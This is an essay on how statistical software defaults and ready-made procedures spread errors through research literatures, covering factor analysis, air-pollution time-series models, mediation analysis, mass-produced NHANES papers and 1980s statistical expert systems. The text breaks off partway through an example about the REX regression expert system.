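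Researchers may not realise that they are doing anything difficult. The journal European Radiology asks them to declare what statistical help they had, and one of the standard answers is that the paper needed no complex statistical methods. Pradhan and colleagues had two medical statisticians read 50 articles that the journal published in 2024. The statisticians thought that 33 used complex methods, but 13 of those 33 included the statement that none were needed. Eleven of the 13 contained a regression model.

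## How does a default setting spread one error through a literature?

Researchers who leave a package's default settings alone all make the same choices, often without noticing that they had other options. If a default suits their data badly, they also make the same mistake, which can appear in hundreds of papers by researchers working independently. A well-documented case in psychology is exploratory factor analysis, a method that looks for a few unobserved traits behind the correlations among many measured variables.

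Suppose 300 people answer 20 questions about how they have been feeling. Answers about poor sleep, tiredness and poor appetite tend to go together, as do answers about worry, dread and tension. A psychologist might suspect that two traits, depression and anxiety, explain the 20 answers. Factor analysis helps test developers decide how many traits, or factors, there are and which questions reflect each one. They then know which answers to add together into a score.

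### Three choices in a factor analysis

The researcher has to choose a way of extracting the factors. The factor model treats each answer as

x = a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + u,

where F₁ and F₂ are a person's levels of the two traits. The numbers a₁ and a₂, called loadings, measure how strongly the question reflects each trait, and u is everything peculiar to that question, including random error. Principal components analysis gives similar-looking output but has no u. It combines the answers into a few weighted totals, or components, that preserve as much of their variation as possible, random error included. That is a good way to condense 20 numbers into three, but a weighted total of the answers isn't a trait that explains them.

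The researcher must also decide how many factors or components to keep, since a program can extract as many components as there are questions. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variation it captures, on a scale where a single question has a variation of 1. Under the eigenvalue rule, also called Kaiser's rule, the researcher keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1.

The remaining choice is how to rotate the solution. Infinitely many sets of loadings fit the data equally well, and rotation picks one that is easy to interpret, ideally one where each question loads strongly on one factor and weakly on the rest. Varimax does this while keeping the factors uncorrelated. Oblique methods let them correlate, which is usually more realistic. For example, people with depression are often anxious too.

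Kellow (2005) wrote in *Exploratory Factor Analysis in Two Measurement Journals* that SPSS and SAS guided users to principal components, the eigenvalue rule and varimax. Psychologists call this combination "Little Jiffy".

### What the eigenvalue rule does with random answers

The rule sounds reasonable. With 20 questions, the eigenvalues add up to 20 and average 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 captures less variation than a single question does. Few researchers would want to name such a component.

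But consider two questions that have nothing to do with each other. In the whole population their correlation is zero and both eigenvalues are exactly 1. In a sample, chance will produce some small correlation r, and the eigenvalues are then

1 + r and 1 − r.

If the sample correlation r between two unrelated questions is 0.1, the eigenvalues are 1.1 and 0.9. The default rule keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, so it keeps the first, and the researcher appears to have found a trait behind both questions. This happens in almost any sample, because r is hardly ever exactly zero.

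The error grows with the number of questions. If 100 people answer 20 questions at random, random matrix theory predicts that about nine of the 20 eigenvalues will be above 1. A researcher who trusted the rule would report about nine factors in random data. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) makes the same criticism and adds that the rule was still the default in some packages.

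The rule also rests on a misreading. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, trace it to Louis Guttman's 1954 theorem. Guttman proved that if the factor model holds exactly in the population, the number of eigenvalues above 1 is a lower limit on the number of factors. Researchers apply this to samples, where the proof doesn't hold, and treat the lower limit as the actual number of factors.

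A better method, parallel analysis, has been available since 1965. The researcher generates random data with the same number of people and questions, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one from the random data. A simpler alternative is the scree test, in which the researcher plots the eigenvalues in descending order and looks for the last big drop.

### Tom Swift's boxes

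In 1967 J. Scott Armstrong published a satirical example of factor analysis. Its hero, Tom Swift, works for a metals company that receives 63 metal boxes, and he wants a short way to classify them. He takes 11 measurements of each box. Armstrong had invented the boxes, so he knew that only five of the measurements were basic: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. The other six, which are volume, weight, surface area, cross-sectional area, total edge length and internal diagonal, can be calculated from these. Weight, for example, is thickness × width × length × density.

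Swift runs a principal components analysis, keeps the components with eigenvalues above 1 and rotates them so that they stay uncorrelated. He gets three components and names them compactness, intensity and shortness. Compactness mixes thickness and width, intensity combines density with cost per pound, and shortness, despite its name, increases with length. Yet the analysis looks very successful because the three components explain 90.7% of the variance in the measurements.

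Swift is still puzzled, so he measures nine more properties, such as hardness and melting point, and tries again. He gets five components, which he calls impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. They explain 90% of the variance but make even less sense to him than the earlier ones.

Armstrong concluded that researchers shouldn't expect factor analysis to produce a theory for them. Preacher and MacCallum think he had shown something else, namely what happens when someone makes a series of poor choices. They couldn't get Swift's data, but the psychologist Ledyard Tucker had reconstructed the correlations by a similar recipe, and the usual bundle again gave three components. The first six eigenvalues were:

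| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (11 measurements) | 6.87 | 1.98 | 1.10 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Ability tests (24 tests) | 8.16 | 2.07 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.01 | 0.92 |

The first three eigenvalues for the boxes add up to 9.95 out of a possible 11, or about 90%. The share is high because so many of the measurements are measures of size. It shows how well three totals summarise Swift's 11 columns of numbers, but not how many basic dimensions the boxes have.

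Keeping the components uncorrelated was a mistake too. Armstrong's method never produced a box thicker than it was wide or wider than it was long, so wide boxes tended to be thick. When Preacher and MacCallum generated 10,000 boxes this way, the correlation between thickness and width was 0.60.

They then repeated the analysis with a proper factor model and an oblique rotation. The scree test and parallel analysis both indicated four factors, which were clearly thickness, width, length, and a combination of density and cost per pound. They argue that nobody should have expected to recover five, because only one of the measurements reflected cost by itself and a common factor needs at least two. The model also assumes that measurements are sums of factors, whereas a volume is a product of dimensions.

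The eigenvalue rule seems to have caused most of the error here. In Armstrong's story, Swift also runs the analysis keeping four components, changing nothing else, and calls them thickness, intensity, length and width. These are the four factors that Preacher and MacCallum found with better methods, apart from the name "intensity".

The rule gave too few factors for the boxes, but with real data it can also give too many. The second row of the table comes from 24 mental tests that 145 Illinois schoolchildren took in about 1937. The rule keeps five components because the fifth eigenvalue is 1.014, although the sixth is barely smaller. The scree test and parallel analysis both suggest four factors, which correspond to verbal ability, speed with numbers, spatial ability and memory. The fifth component takes some of its tests from the spatial and memory groups and is hard to interpret.

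### How many researchers followed the defaults?

Kellow found 212 exploratory factor analyses in articles published from January 1998 to October 2003 in *Educational and Psychological Measurement* and *Personality and Individual Differences*, two journals that publish a lot of factor analysis. More recently, Izquierdo, Olea and Abad (2014), in *Exploratory factor analysis in validation studies*, examined 117 analyses from three Spanish psychology journals.

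| | 1998–2003 | 2011–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 64% | 58% |
| Eigenvalue rule, alone or with another rule | 45% | at least 40% |
| Varimax rotation | 47% | 46% |

The last figure covers only the 92 analyses with two or more factors. The journals are different, so the small declines don't mean much. But there is no sign of a big change, even though methodologists had criticised the bundle for decades.

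Reviews of narrower topics found similar patterns. *Dimensionality of the Pittsburgh Sleep Quality Index* (2018) reviewed factor studies of a single sleep questionnaire and found that 18 used principal components and 15 used the eigenvalue rule. The choice of rotation varied more: eight studies used varimax and eight used one of the oblique methods. *A Systematic Review of Methods and Criteria Standard Proposal* covered 45 studies in team sports. All of them used principal components, and 62% used the eigenvalue rule.

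*Readiness to the privatization of the health system in Saudi Arabia* still used the whole bundle in 2025, applying it to 25 questions about organisational change and keeping seven components. The seventh had an eigenvalue of 1.04, so it captured barely more variation than a single question.

These percentages show how often analyses used each default, and using a default doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. They also don't show how many analyses used all three at once. Preacher and MacCallum accept that the three defaults together can work well if the measurements contain little error and the factors are almost uncorrelated, though they doubt this happens often.

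In 1999, Fabrigar and colleagues tried to check the consequences by asking psychologists for the data behind published analyses. The psychologist Karl Wuensch summarises the results in East Carolina University's *Review of Article on Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis*. Most of the researchers didn't provide their data. In the data that others shared, an oblique rotation often gave a slightly clearer solution than varimax, but the pattern of loadings was almost always the same. So the varimax default was probably fairly harmless in many papers. The eigenvalue rule is more worrying, because an extra or missing factor changes what a questionnaire appears to measure.

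### Did the packages cause this, or did researchers copy each other?

Kellow blamed the "hegemony of default settings". Wuensch also suspected the SPSS defaults and said that a person can point and click without understanding anything about factor analysis.

But the bundle didn't originate with the packages. Armstrong's Tom Swift used it in 1967, the year before SPSS first ran. By 1970 it was familiar enough that Henry Kaiser, the psychologist who had devised varimax, published an article called "A second generation Little Jiffy". A student could have learned all three choices from a teacher or a textbook and made them in any program.

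Kellow's results show that researchers can settle on a convention without a software default. Researchers also have to decide how large a loading must be before they treat a question as part of a factor, and neither SPSS nor SAS had a default cut-off for this. Most authors still used a fixed one, usually .3 or .4, and Kellow traced both numbers to textbooks.

Convenience seems to matter as well. Oblique rotations are in the same menu as varimax, and both journal reviews found them about as common. Parallel analysis took extra work because the major packages didn't include it, and only about 8% of the analyses that Kellow examined used it. Neither imitation of older papers nor defaults alone would explain why oblique rotation was about as common as varimax.

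I think the most plausible explanation combines the two. Programmers built in what competent researchers did in the 1960s, and the packages then helped to preserve it. Some of those practices were defensible at the time. Preacher and MacCallum concede that in 1967 no completely satisfactory automatic method of oblique rotation existed. By the time better methods arrived, a new user could find the old set of methods in the software, the textbooks and the journals, and each made the others look right.

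### A default that misled experts

Something similar happened to leading biostatisticians, who wrote their own commands and knew far more about their models than the average SPSS user, so poor training does not explain all of this.

They were studying whether more people die on days when the air contains more particles. The effect is small, and cold weather, heatwaves and flu epidemics also raise the number of deaths. Many researchers dealt with this by using a generalized additive model, a kind of regression that can include smooth curves of any shape. In simplified form it is

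log(expected deaths) = α + β × particles + f(temperature) + g(date) + day of the week,

where β measures the effect of the particles and f and g are the curves for weather and for season and longer-term trends. As with logistic regression, the program works in rounds. It estimates one part, subtracts it, fits the next part to what is left and carries on until another round makes little difference.

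A setting controls how small the change between rounds must be before the program stops. By default, the `gam` function in version 3.4 of S-Plus stopped when the change fell below 0.001, or after ten rounds. Those defaults are fine for many purposes. But particle levels also vary with the weather and the season, so a program that stops too early can leave some of the effect of weather and season in the estimated effect of pollution.

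Dominici, McDermott and colleagues (2002), in *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies*, tested this with simulated data. They used real figures for Pittsburgh to generate 1,000 artificial series of daily deaths in which the true effect of particles was a 0.51% rise in deaths for every extra 10 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³). With the default settings, the average estimate was 36% too high, or 42% too high with another type of smooth curve. They then cut the tolerance from 0.001 to 10⁻¹⁵ and allowed 1,000 rounds, which reduced the errors to 7% and 18%. A different model, which uses curves with a fixed number of pieces and doesn't need this fitting procedure, had errors of 2% and 9%.

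The group then reanalysed its own study of the 90 largest American cities, one of the most important in the field. These were the estimated rises in daily deaths for an extra 10 µg/m³ of particles:

| Method | Rise in deaths | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, default settings | 0.41% | 0.05 |
| Same model, strict settings | 0.27% | 0.05 |
| Different model | 0.21% | 0.06 |

Increases of 0.41%, 0.27% and 0.21% mean 41, 27 and 21 extra deaths in a period when 10,000 people would otherwise have died. The stricter settings account for the fall from 0.41% to 0.27%, and changing the model accounts for the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Pollution Deaths Overstated, Study Finds* (2002) reported that deaths due to dirty air were only about half as common as researchers had first believed, and attributed this to a software glitch, but that comparison of the first row with the last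 also includes the effect of changing the model.

Samet, Dominici and colleagues (2002) wrote in *New Problems for an Old Design* that the evidence linking particles to deaths remained strong, though the estimated number of deaths was smaller. They also discussed a separate flaw in `gam`, found by other researchers, that could make estimates for single cities look more precise than they were. This flaw didn't affect the precision of the combined estimate for the 90 cities.

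The discovery came while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was reviewing its limits on particles. In May 2002 the agency had released the third draft of its summary of the science, which relied heavily on studies of this kind. It then encouraged researchers to redo the affected analyses and asked the Health Effects Institute, which it funds jointly with industry, to have experts review them. According to Dominici, McDermott and Hastie (2004), in *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality*, officials identified nearly 40 published articles for reanalysis. The results went into a fourth draft in June 2003. EPA gives its own account in *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2006).

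The software problem therefore delayed the review, but it wasn't the only cause. Environmental groups sued the EPA in 2003 for being late, and the agency didn't finish the scientific summary until October 2004, after several more consultations. Despite the error, the EPA tightened the rules in 2006, cutting the daily limit for fine particles from 65 to 35 µg/m³ and leaving the annual limit at 15.

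Dominici and colleagues wrote that using the default settings had been "standard practice in environmental epidemiology" until they began to investigate. Their expertise didn't prevent the mistake when they first ran the analysis, but it helped them find it, because they went back to test how much their results depended on details of the model. Someone who didn't know that the program worked in rounds would have had no reason to ask when it stopped.

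### Why shared errors are harder to notice

Mistakes that researchers make independently tend to cancel out when someone combines their results. Mistakes that come from a shared default don't. Suppose each city's estimate contains the same bias, b, plus a chance error with standard deviation s. For the average of n cities, the expected squared error is

b² + s²/n.

Adding more cities reduces the random error but not the error from the default setting. In the air-pollution study, combining 90 cities brought the standard error down to 0.05 percentage points, but the stricter settings moved the estimate by 0.14, almost three times as much. The usual margin of two standard errors around the original estimate of 0.41% gives a range of 0.31% to 0.51%, which excludes both later estimates.

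The same problem arises when several teams study the same question. In an invented example, nine teams analyse a questionnaire, and each has a 30% chance of reporting the wrong number of factors. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that most of the teams are wrong is about 10%. If they all use the same default, and it leads all of them right or all of them wrong, the chance is 30%. A study that counted errors in such papers would find an average rate of 30% in both cases, so it wouldn't reveal that the teams' agreement in the second case was worthless as a check.

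Using different software can reveal such problems. While Silvia Grieder and a co-author were trying to publish a factor analysis, a reviewer suggested repeating it in a second program, and the results didn't match. Grieder and Steiner (2021), in *Algorithmic jingle jungle*, then compared SPSS with a popular add-on for R. They chose the same extraction method and the same oblique rotation in both, but the programs carried them out differently. In 42% of 247 real data sets, the two programs assigned at least one question or test to different factors. Neither program was best for every kind of data. If everyone had used SPSS, the results would have matched, and nobody would have known that they depended on the software.

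One advantage of a shared error is that people can correct it all at once if they know where it occurred. The EPA could draw up a list of articles because only a few studies mattered to its review and it knew which ones had used the method. When spreadsheets turn gene names into dates, anyone can search for the dates. Other errors are much harder to trace.

In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested three widely used brain imaging packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, on scans of 499 healthy people lying at rest. They divided the people into random groups and compared the groups' brain activity, which should not have differed. The packages should have given false alarms in 5% of the comparisons, but with some settings they gave them in up to 70%. False alarms were most common with a loose threshold for deciding which neighbouring points belong to the same active region. FSL used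 this threshold by default, while SPM's default was stricter and gave far fewer false alarms.

The original article cast doubt on some 40,000 studies, roughly the whole literature on this type of scan, but many of them hadn't used the methods at fault. The journal later published a correction that removed the number. Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had the most serious problem, but many papers didn't report their settings in enough detail for an exact count.

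It would be just as hard to list the factor analyses that the eigenvalue rule has distorted. In the Spanish journals that Izquierdo and colleagues examined, 36% of the analyses didn't name the software and 23% didn't explain how the authors had chosen the number of factors.

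## What happens when a demanding method becomes a ready-made procedure?

The air-pollution researchers could correct their estimates by changing a setting and running the program again. Other errors can't be fixed this way. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is wrong because the researcher can't answer the question with the data. Demanding methods usually depend on assumptions about the world, which a researcher has to defend using knowledge of the subject. Turning such a method into a ready-made procedure makes the calculation easy, but the assumptions are as hard to defend as before.

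### Mediation analysis in one command

Mediation analysis tries to explain how one thing affects another. If exercise improves mood, a psychologist may want to know whether it does so by improving sleep. Sleep would then be the mediator. With X for exercise, M for sleep and Y for mood, the usual analysis fits two regressions:

M = constant + aX + error

Y = constant + c′X + bM + error

Here a is the gain in sleep from one more unit of exercise, and b is the gain in mood from one more unit of sleep among people who exercise the same amount. Their product, ab, is the indirect effect, the part of exercise's effect on mood that goes through sleep. The direct effect, c′, is the rest of exercise's effect on mood.

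Many psychologists do this with PROCESS, an add-on for SPSS by Andrew Hayes that also runs in SAS and R. Hayes and Lunney (2025), in *Consequences of and Remedies for Unaccounted-for Random Measurement Error in Mediation Analysis*, use the example of a therapy that might relieve post-traumatic stress by way of social support. Apart from one optional setting, the SPSS command is:

`process y=ptsd/x=cbt/m=support.`

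PROCESS fits both regressions and multiplies a by b. To judge whether the result could be due to chance, it draws thousands of new samples from the data, recalculates ab in each and reports the range containing most of the results. If the range excludes zero, users call the indirect effect significant. In *Contemporary Understanding of Mediation Testing*, Meule (2019) found that Hayes's book, the official guide to PROCESS, had more than 18,000 citations on Google Scholar.

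### How a hidden cause produces a false indirect effect

The product ab is the true indirect effect only if nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose researchers assign people at random to different amounts of exercise, and each extra unit improves sleep by 0.5. Neither sleep nor exercise has any effect on mood. But people with calmer jobs both sleep better and feel happier, and nobody has measured how calm their jobs are. If U stands for calm at work, then

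M = 0.5X + U + noise

Y = U + noise,

where X, U and the two noise terms are unrelated to each other and each have a variance of 1.

PROCESS estimates a correctly, as 0.5. The trouble is b. Among people who exercise equally, sleep varies for two equally important reasons, calm at work and noise. Someone who sleeps one unit better than the others therefore has, on average, 0.5 units more calm, and is 0.5 units happier because of it. The regression attributes this to sleep:

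b = variance of U / (variance of U + variance of the noise in M) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

The estimated indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the true one is zero.

The regression also gets the direct effect wrong. If two people sleep equally well but one exercised a unit more, the extra exercise should have added 0.5 to that person's sleep, so something else must have taken 0.5 away. On average, half of this shortfall comes from a less calm job, which lowers mood by 0.25. The regression attributes this drop to exercise, giving it a direct effect of −0.25. A psychologist could easily report as a discovery that exercise lifts mood by improving sleep and lowers it by tiring people out, and that the two effects cancel.

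More data would make the mistake look more certain. With 400 people, the 95% range for the indirect effect would run from about 0.17 to 0.33, and with 1,600 people from about 0.21 to 0.29. Assigning exercise at random doesn't help either, because it protects only a. To protect b, the researchers would have to vary sleep at random too, or measure how calm people's jobs are and add that to the second regression. Adding it would bring b down to zero. PROCESS accepts such variables, but the researchers have to think of them, preferably before they collect the data.

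The data on exercise, sleep and mood would not reveal the problem. *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class* (Cintron and Thoemmes, 2026) shows that 25 different causal models, some with hidden causes, fit the same three variables equally well. Some reviewers ask authors to swap the mediator and the outcome and see which version gives the larger indirect effect, but the false model can have the larger one. In one of the paper's examples, the indirect effect is 0.04 in the true model and 0.65 in the swapped one.

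### How often do researchers address the assumption?

*A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* (Rizzo, Cashin and colleagues, 2022) examined a random sample of 50 health studies from 2017 to 2019 that used mediation analysis without a randomised treatment. Only about 30% considered anything that might affect both the mediator and the outcome. Five of the 50 stated the assumptions needed for a causal conclusion, and seven tested how sensitive their results were to hidden causes or similar problems. In 32 of the studies, the researchers measured everything at the same time, so the data couldn't show whether the supposed cause came first.

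The sample is small and covers mediation analysis in general, not just PROCESS. The review also checked only what authors reported. Some may have considered hidden causes without mentioning them, but readers of most of these papers couldn't have known. Randomised trials may be little better. Rizzo and colleagues cite a review in which 57% of trials didn't report adjusting for causes shared by the mediator and the outcome.

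### One survey and hundreds of similar papers

Sometimes the data are ready-made as well as the method. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines around 10,000 people every two years, and anyone can download the results. Free add-ons for R and the programming language Python fetch the data and help analyse them.

In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) looked for papers that use NHANES to link a single factor to a single health condition. They searched two databases for titles containing "NHANES", "association" or "correlation", and "cross-sectional" or "population", then read the candidates and kept 341. About four a year were published from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

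Most of the single-factor papers adjusted for age, sex, smoking and the like. Suchak and colleagues object that conditions such as depression have many interacting causes, and that looking at one at a time makes it hard to tell a specific cause from a general sign of poor health. NHANES also recruits new people for each survey, so it can't show what happened first in anyone's life. One paper in the collection treats an inflammation marker as a possible predictor of gum disease, and another treats the same marker as the outcome.

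Chance can also produce significant results. The latest survey contains over 700 variables, which can be paired in about 245,000 ways. If no two of them were really related, about 12,000 pairs would still come out significant at the .05 level. An author who publishes one of these pairs may have done nothing visibly wrong, and a reviewer who sees only that paper has no reason to correct for the others.

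To see how much this could matter, Suchak and colleagues took the 28 papers on depression and treated them as one large study. They applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which aims to limit the share of false alarms among the results that someone declares significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts each one:

adjusted p = p × m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m) / rank,

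where m is the number of tests. With 28 tests the sum in brackets is 3.93. The link between muscle mass and depression had a p-value of .008, the 15th smallest, so its adjusted value is .008 × 28 × 3.93 / 15 = .059, and it is no longer significant. Only 13 of the 28 links survived.

The other 15 could still be true, since a real but weak effect can also fail a strict test. But the 28 links are only the published ones. Nobody knows how many others researchers tried and dropped, and a fair correction might have to count those too. A link that survives the correction also isn't necessarily causal, because a hidden cause can produce a tiny p-value in a survey of thousands of people, as it did in the exercise example.

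Suchak and colleagues also checked which years of data each paper used. For one inflammation index, they judged that 10 of 14 papers had used less data than was available. Two papers linked the index to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, though the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. The ten surveys between 1999 and 2018 alone allow 55 different unbroken periods, so an author can try several and report the one with the best p-value, which is a form of p-hacking. Some gaps may be innocent, though. The pandemic cut short the 2019–2020 survey, which could explain why many authors stopped at 2018.

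### Duplicates, and the same pattern in other datasets

Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, counted 411 NHANES papers that examined the same factor and condition in the same population as at least one other paper. The yearly count rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024. Six papers within a year linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease.

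Repetition can make a weak finding look well established. Three of the papers reported a link between low vitamin D and depression. Another group had found that the link disappeared in NHANES after adjusting for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food, so poverty and poor diet may explain it, like calm jobs in the exercise example. The three simpler papers had 30 citations in total, and the more careful one had two.

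The pattern extends well beyond NHANES. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, examined 36 health datasets and found signs of mass production in nine. Researchers published 23,005 papers using those nine datasets in 2025, three times as many as in 2022 and about twice as many as the earlier trend predicted. The 11,577 papers above the trend aren't necessarily all bad, because the excess measures growth in the number of papers, not their quality.

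### What publishers did

In May 2025 the publisher Frontiers began requiring independent validation of every study based on a health dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025). Since July 2024, one of its journals, Frontiers in Pharmacology, had rejected 739 papers that used the American database of suspected drug side effects. That database collects reports of side effects but doesn't record how many people took each drug without trouble.

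PLOS also tightened its rules. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that neither publisher will now consider a study based on NHANES alone. PLOS describes its policy more mildly, as common standards for the research question and the age of the data. The Journal of Global Health introduced a checklist instead. In NYU Tandon's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*, Rumi Chunara, a researcher who sometimes uses public data, considers the publishers' policies reasonable and thinks checklists take a lot of time but improve the work.

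Independent validation should remove many chance findings, since a fluke in one survey seldom appears in another. It is much less useful against hidden causes. If poor people in two countries tend to have both worse diets and more depression, surveys in both countries could show a link between vitamin D and depression even if vitamin D has no effect on depression.

Another option is to restrict access. Suchak and colleagues want researchers to apply for NHANES data and include an application number in their papers, as UK Biobank, a large British health study, already requires. *Safeguarding open science from exploitative practices* (2025) also discusses controlled access. But Spick and colleagues found signs that papers were being mass-produced from nine datasets, including UK Biobank, so requiring an application is not enough by itself.

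### Mendelian randomization

Mendelian randomization appeals to researchers partly because it offers a way round hidden causes. Children inherit gene variants from their parents more or less by lottery. People with a variant that raises vitamin D should therefore have much the same diets and incomes as everyone else. If vitamin D strengthens bones, they should also have stronger bones. With one variant, the estimate is

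effect of vitamin D on bones = effect of the variant on bones / effect of the variant on vitamin D.

In the two-sample version, the two effects on the right come from studies of different people. Public databases list such effects for huge numbers of variants, and ready-made code selects the relevant ones and combines them, so the analyst doesn't need to see any individual patient's data.

The division is easy, but the estimate is valid only if the variant affects the outcome solely through the factor under study. Suppose a variant raises the factor by 0.2 units and the outcome by 0.02, so the estimated effect is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1. The estimate would still be 0.1 if the factor did nothing and the variant affected the outcome through appetite instead. To rule this out, the researcher needs to know something about the biology.

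*Investigating the transparency of reporting in two-sample summary data Mendelian randomization studies* reviewed 87 studies that used MR-Base, one of the most popular platforms for this method. On average, the studies reported about half the items on a checklist. Only 44% gave enough detail to judge whether the variants affected the factor under study, and 31% gave enough to judge whether something else might influence both the variants and the outcome.

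*Expectations for Mendelian randomization research in PLOS One* (Pruller, Mockridge and Vousden, 2025) reports that the number of Mendelian randomization publications has almost doubled every year since 2022, to just over 6,500 in 2024. *PLOS One* alone received nearly 1,800 such submissions that year. Frontiers began requiring independent validation in July 2024, and *PLOS Genetics* published its own expectations for these papers in 2025.

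*Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization* lists an inappropriate research question first among five common failings. It says a paper that fails basic checks may be meaningless "even if it is technically flawless", and suggests that editors can reject many such papers without peer review. *The proliferation of derivative and redundant studies in endocrinology* gives examples of a good question and a pointless one. Doctors had long known that people with more vitamin D have denser bones, but the reason might be that these people spend more time being active outdoors. Mendelian randomization was a sensible way to check, and it found no evidence that vitamin D was the cause. Nobody doubts that premature menopause causes osteoporosis, so a genetic study of this would add nothing.

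### How much of the growth is due to AI?

Much of this growth coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, and Suchak and colleagues discuss it as a risk of "AI-supported" research, but they use the term broadly. They call NHANES "AI-ready" because software can load it directly, and most of the 341 papers they examined used a standard form of regression. In their suggested rejection letter, they blame R and Python packages for making the studies easy.

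The dates also show that chatbots can't have started the growth. Suchak and colleagues' counts imply 11 papers from 2021 and 33 from 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, too late to help with almost any of those 33. It may well have contributed to the much larger increases in 2023 and 2024, but so could better packages, word of mouth, and paper mills, which sell ready-written papers to researchers who need publications. Spick and colleagues found that the number of papers from China using the nine datasets they studied rose 4.2-fold between 2022 and 2025, compared with 1.9-fold in the rest of the world. A difference that large suggests local incentives to publish matter too.

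The best direct evidence is about what AI can do. Maupin and colleagues had chatbots rewrite three sets of published NHANES papers, and produced three "new" papers in about two hours each, with invented numbers made by altering the originals. In a leading plagiarism checker, no single source accounted for more than 5% of the text, so none of the three would normally have been flagged. This shows that someone could use AI to disguise duplicates. But Maupin and colleagues acknowledge that their counts "do not provide the mechanism", and none of these studies measured how many authors used AI to choose, run or write up an analysis.

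### The case for ready-made procedures

The same convenience also spreads better methods. Before PROCESS, many psychologists tested for mediation using steps that Reuben Baron and David Kenny published in 1986. They first checked whether the predictor was significantly related to the outcome, and stopped if it wasn't. Methodologists now consider this rule obsolete because two real indirect effects can cancel each other out. In Meule's example, impulsive people may gain weight by overeating and lose weight by using drugs. PROCESS gave ordinary SPSS users a ready-made version of a better test, while the major packages hadn't done the same for parallel analysis.

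Newer versions of PROCESS can also correct for imprecise measurement of the mediator, which usually makes an indirect effect look too small. The user adds `relm=0.7` to the command to specify that 70% of the variation in the measured scores is real. Without PROCESS, most psychologists would probably never have tried this correction.

Some people kept thinking in the old way after they got the better test. Meule lists 20 articles from 2018 that cited Hayes's book but still described their results in terms of the old steps or made similar mistakes. Meule chose these examples from more than 5,000 articles, so they don't give an error rate. Hayes had also seen many such cases, and advises against using PROCESS without knowing what it does.

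Neither improvement would help in the exercise example. Exercise and mood are unrelated overall, so the old steps would have stopped the researcher by luck, while the newer test would find the false effect. If the researcher had measured sleep imprecisely, the correction would restore the false effect to its full 0.25.

Open data can be defended in a similar way. Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets* that open data can "democratize science". A researcher without money for a survey can use NHANES to learn how common gum disease is in the United States, and the data are well suited to that question. It is much harder to find out whether gum disease causes depression, but the same add-on will fetch the data for both questions.

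## Why did the expert systems of the 1980s fail to put a statistician inside the software?

In the early 1980s, several groups of statisticians had the idea of writing down what a good statistician does and building it into statistics packages, which lacked that expertise. John Chambers warned in 1981 that cheap computing would lead to a lot of incorrect analysis. That same year he, Daryl Pregibon and another colleague tried a first experiment with this approach.

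The method came from artificial intelligence. An expert system was a program that applied rules taken from a human specialist, and the best-known examples diagnosed diseases. A statistical expert system would do the same with a statistician's rules. One big difference, Hand pointed out, was that a medical system had only what the doctor typed in, while a statistical one could also examine the data. If a column contained only 0, 1 and 2, for instance, the program could prompt the user to say whether these were amounts or labels, which might have stopped someone from adding up codes that stood for religions.

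In 1985 the statistician Gerald Hahn distinguished three levels of ambition for expert systems. At the lowest level, software would refer users to a suitable method or reference. At the next, the programs that ran the analyses would include guidance, and at the highest, software would take over the consultation itself. The easiest packages to use were also the easiest to misuse, and Hand hoped expert systems would resolve this dilemma, because they could both show people how to apply a method and protect them from applying it wrongly. He called such systems the only way to stop misuse from getting worse.

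### How REX analysed data

The most famous attempt was REX (Regression EXpert), which Pregibon and William Gale built at Bell Laboratories. *Artificial Intelligence and Statistics* (1986), an abstract from the laboratory, explains that untrained people couldn't use existing software safely because they didn't know how real data differ from textbook data, or what to do about the differences.

The user gave REX measurements of two variables and had to know already that a regression was what they wanted. According to Gale, in *Statistical applications of artificial intelligence and knowledge engineering*, REX asked a few questions, such as how thorough to be, and then worked like this:

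1. Assume that a straight line fits the data, and find the line with the smallest total of squared errors.
2. Check the assumptions behind that line. Look for problems in each variable, then for curvature, then for patterns in the residuals, which are the gaps between the data and the line.
3. If a check fails, look for a change to the data, the model or the fitting method that would fix the problem. Suggest it to the user, with a graph and an explanation if the user wants them.
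4. Carry on until no problem remains, or until there is one that REX can't fix acceptably. Print a four-page report in English.

Here is an invented example, in which a colony of bacteria doubles every hour:

| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Best straight line | −386 | 189 | 763 | 1,337 | 1,911 | 2,486 |

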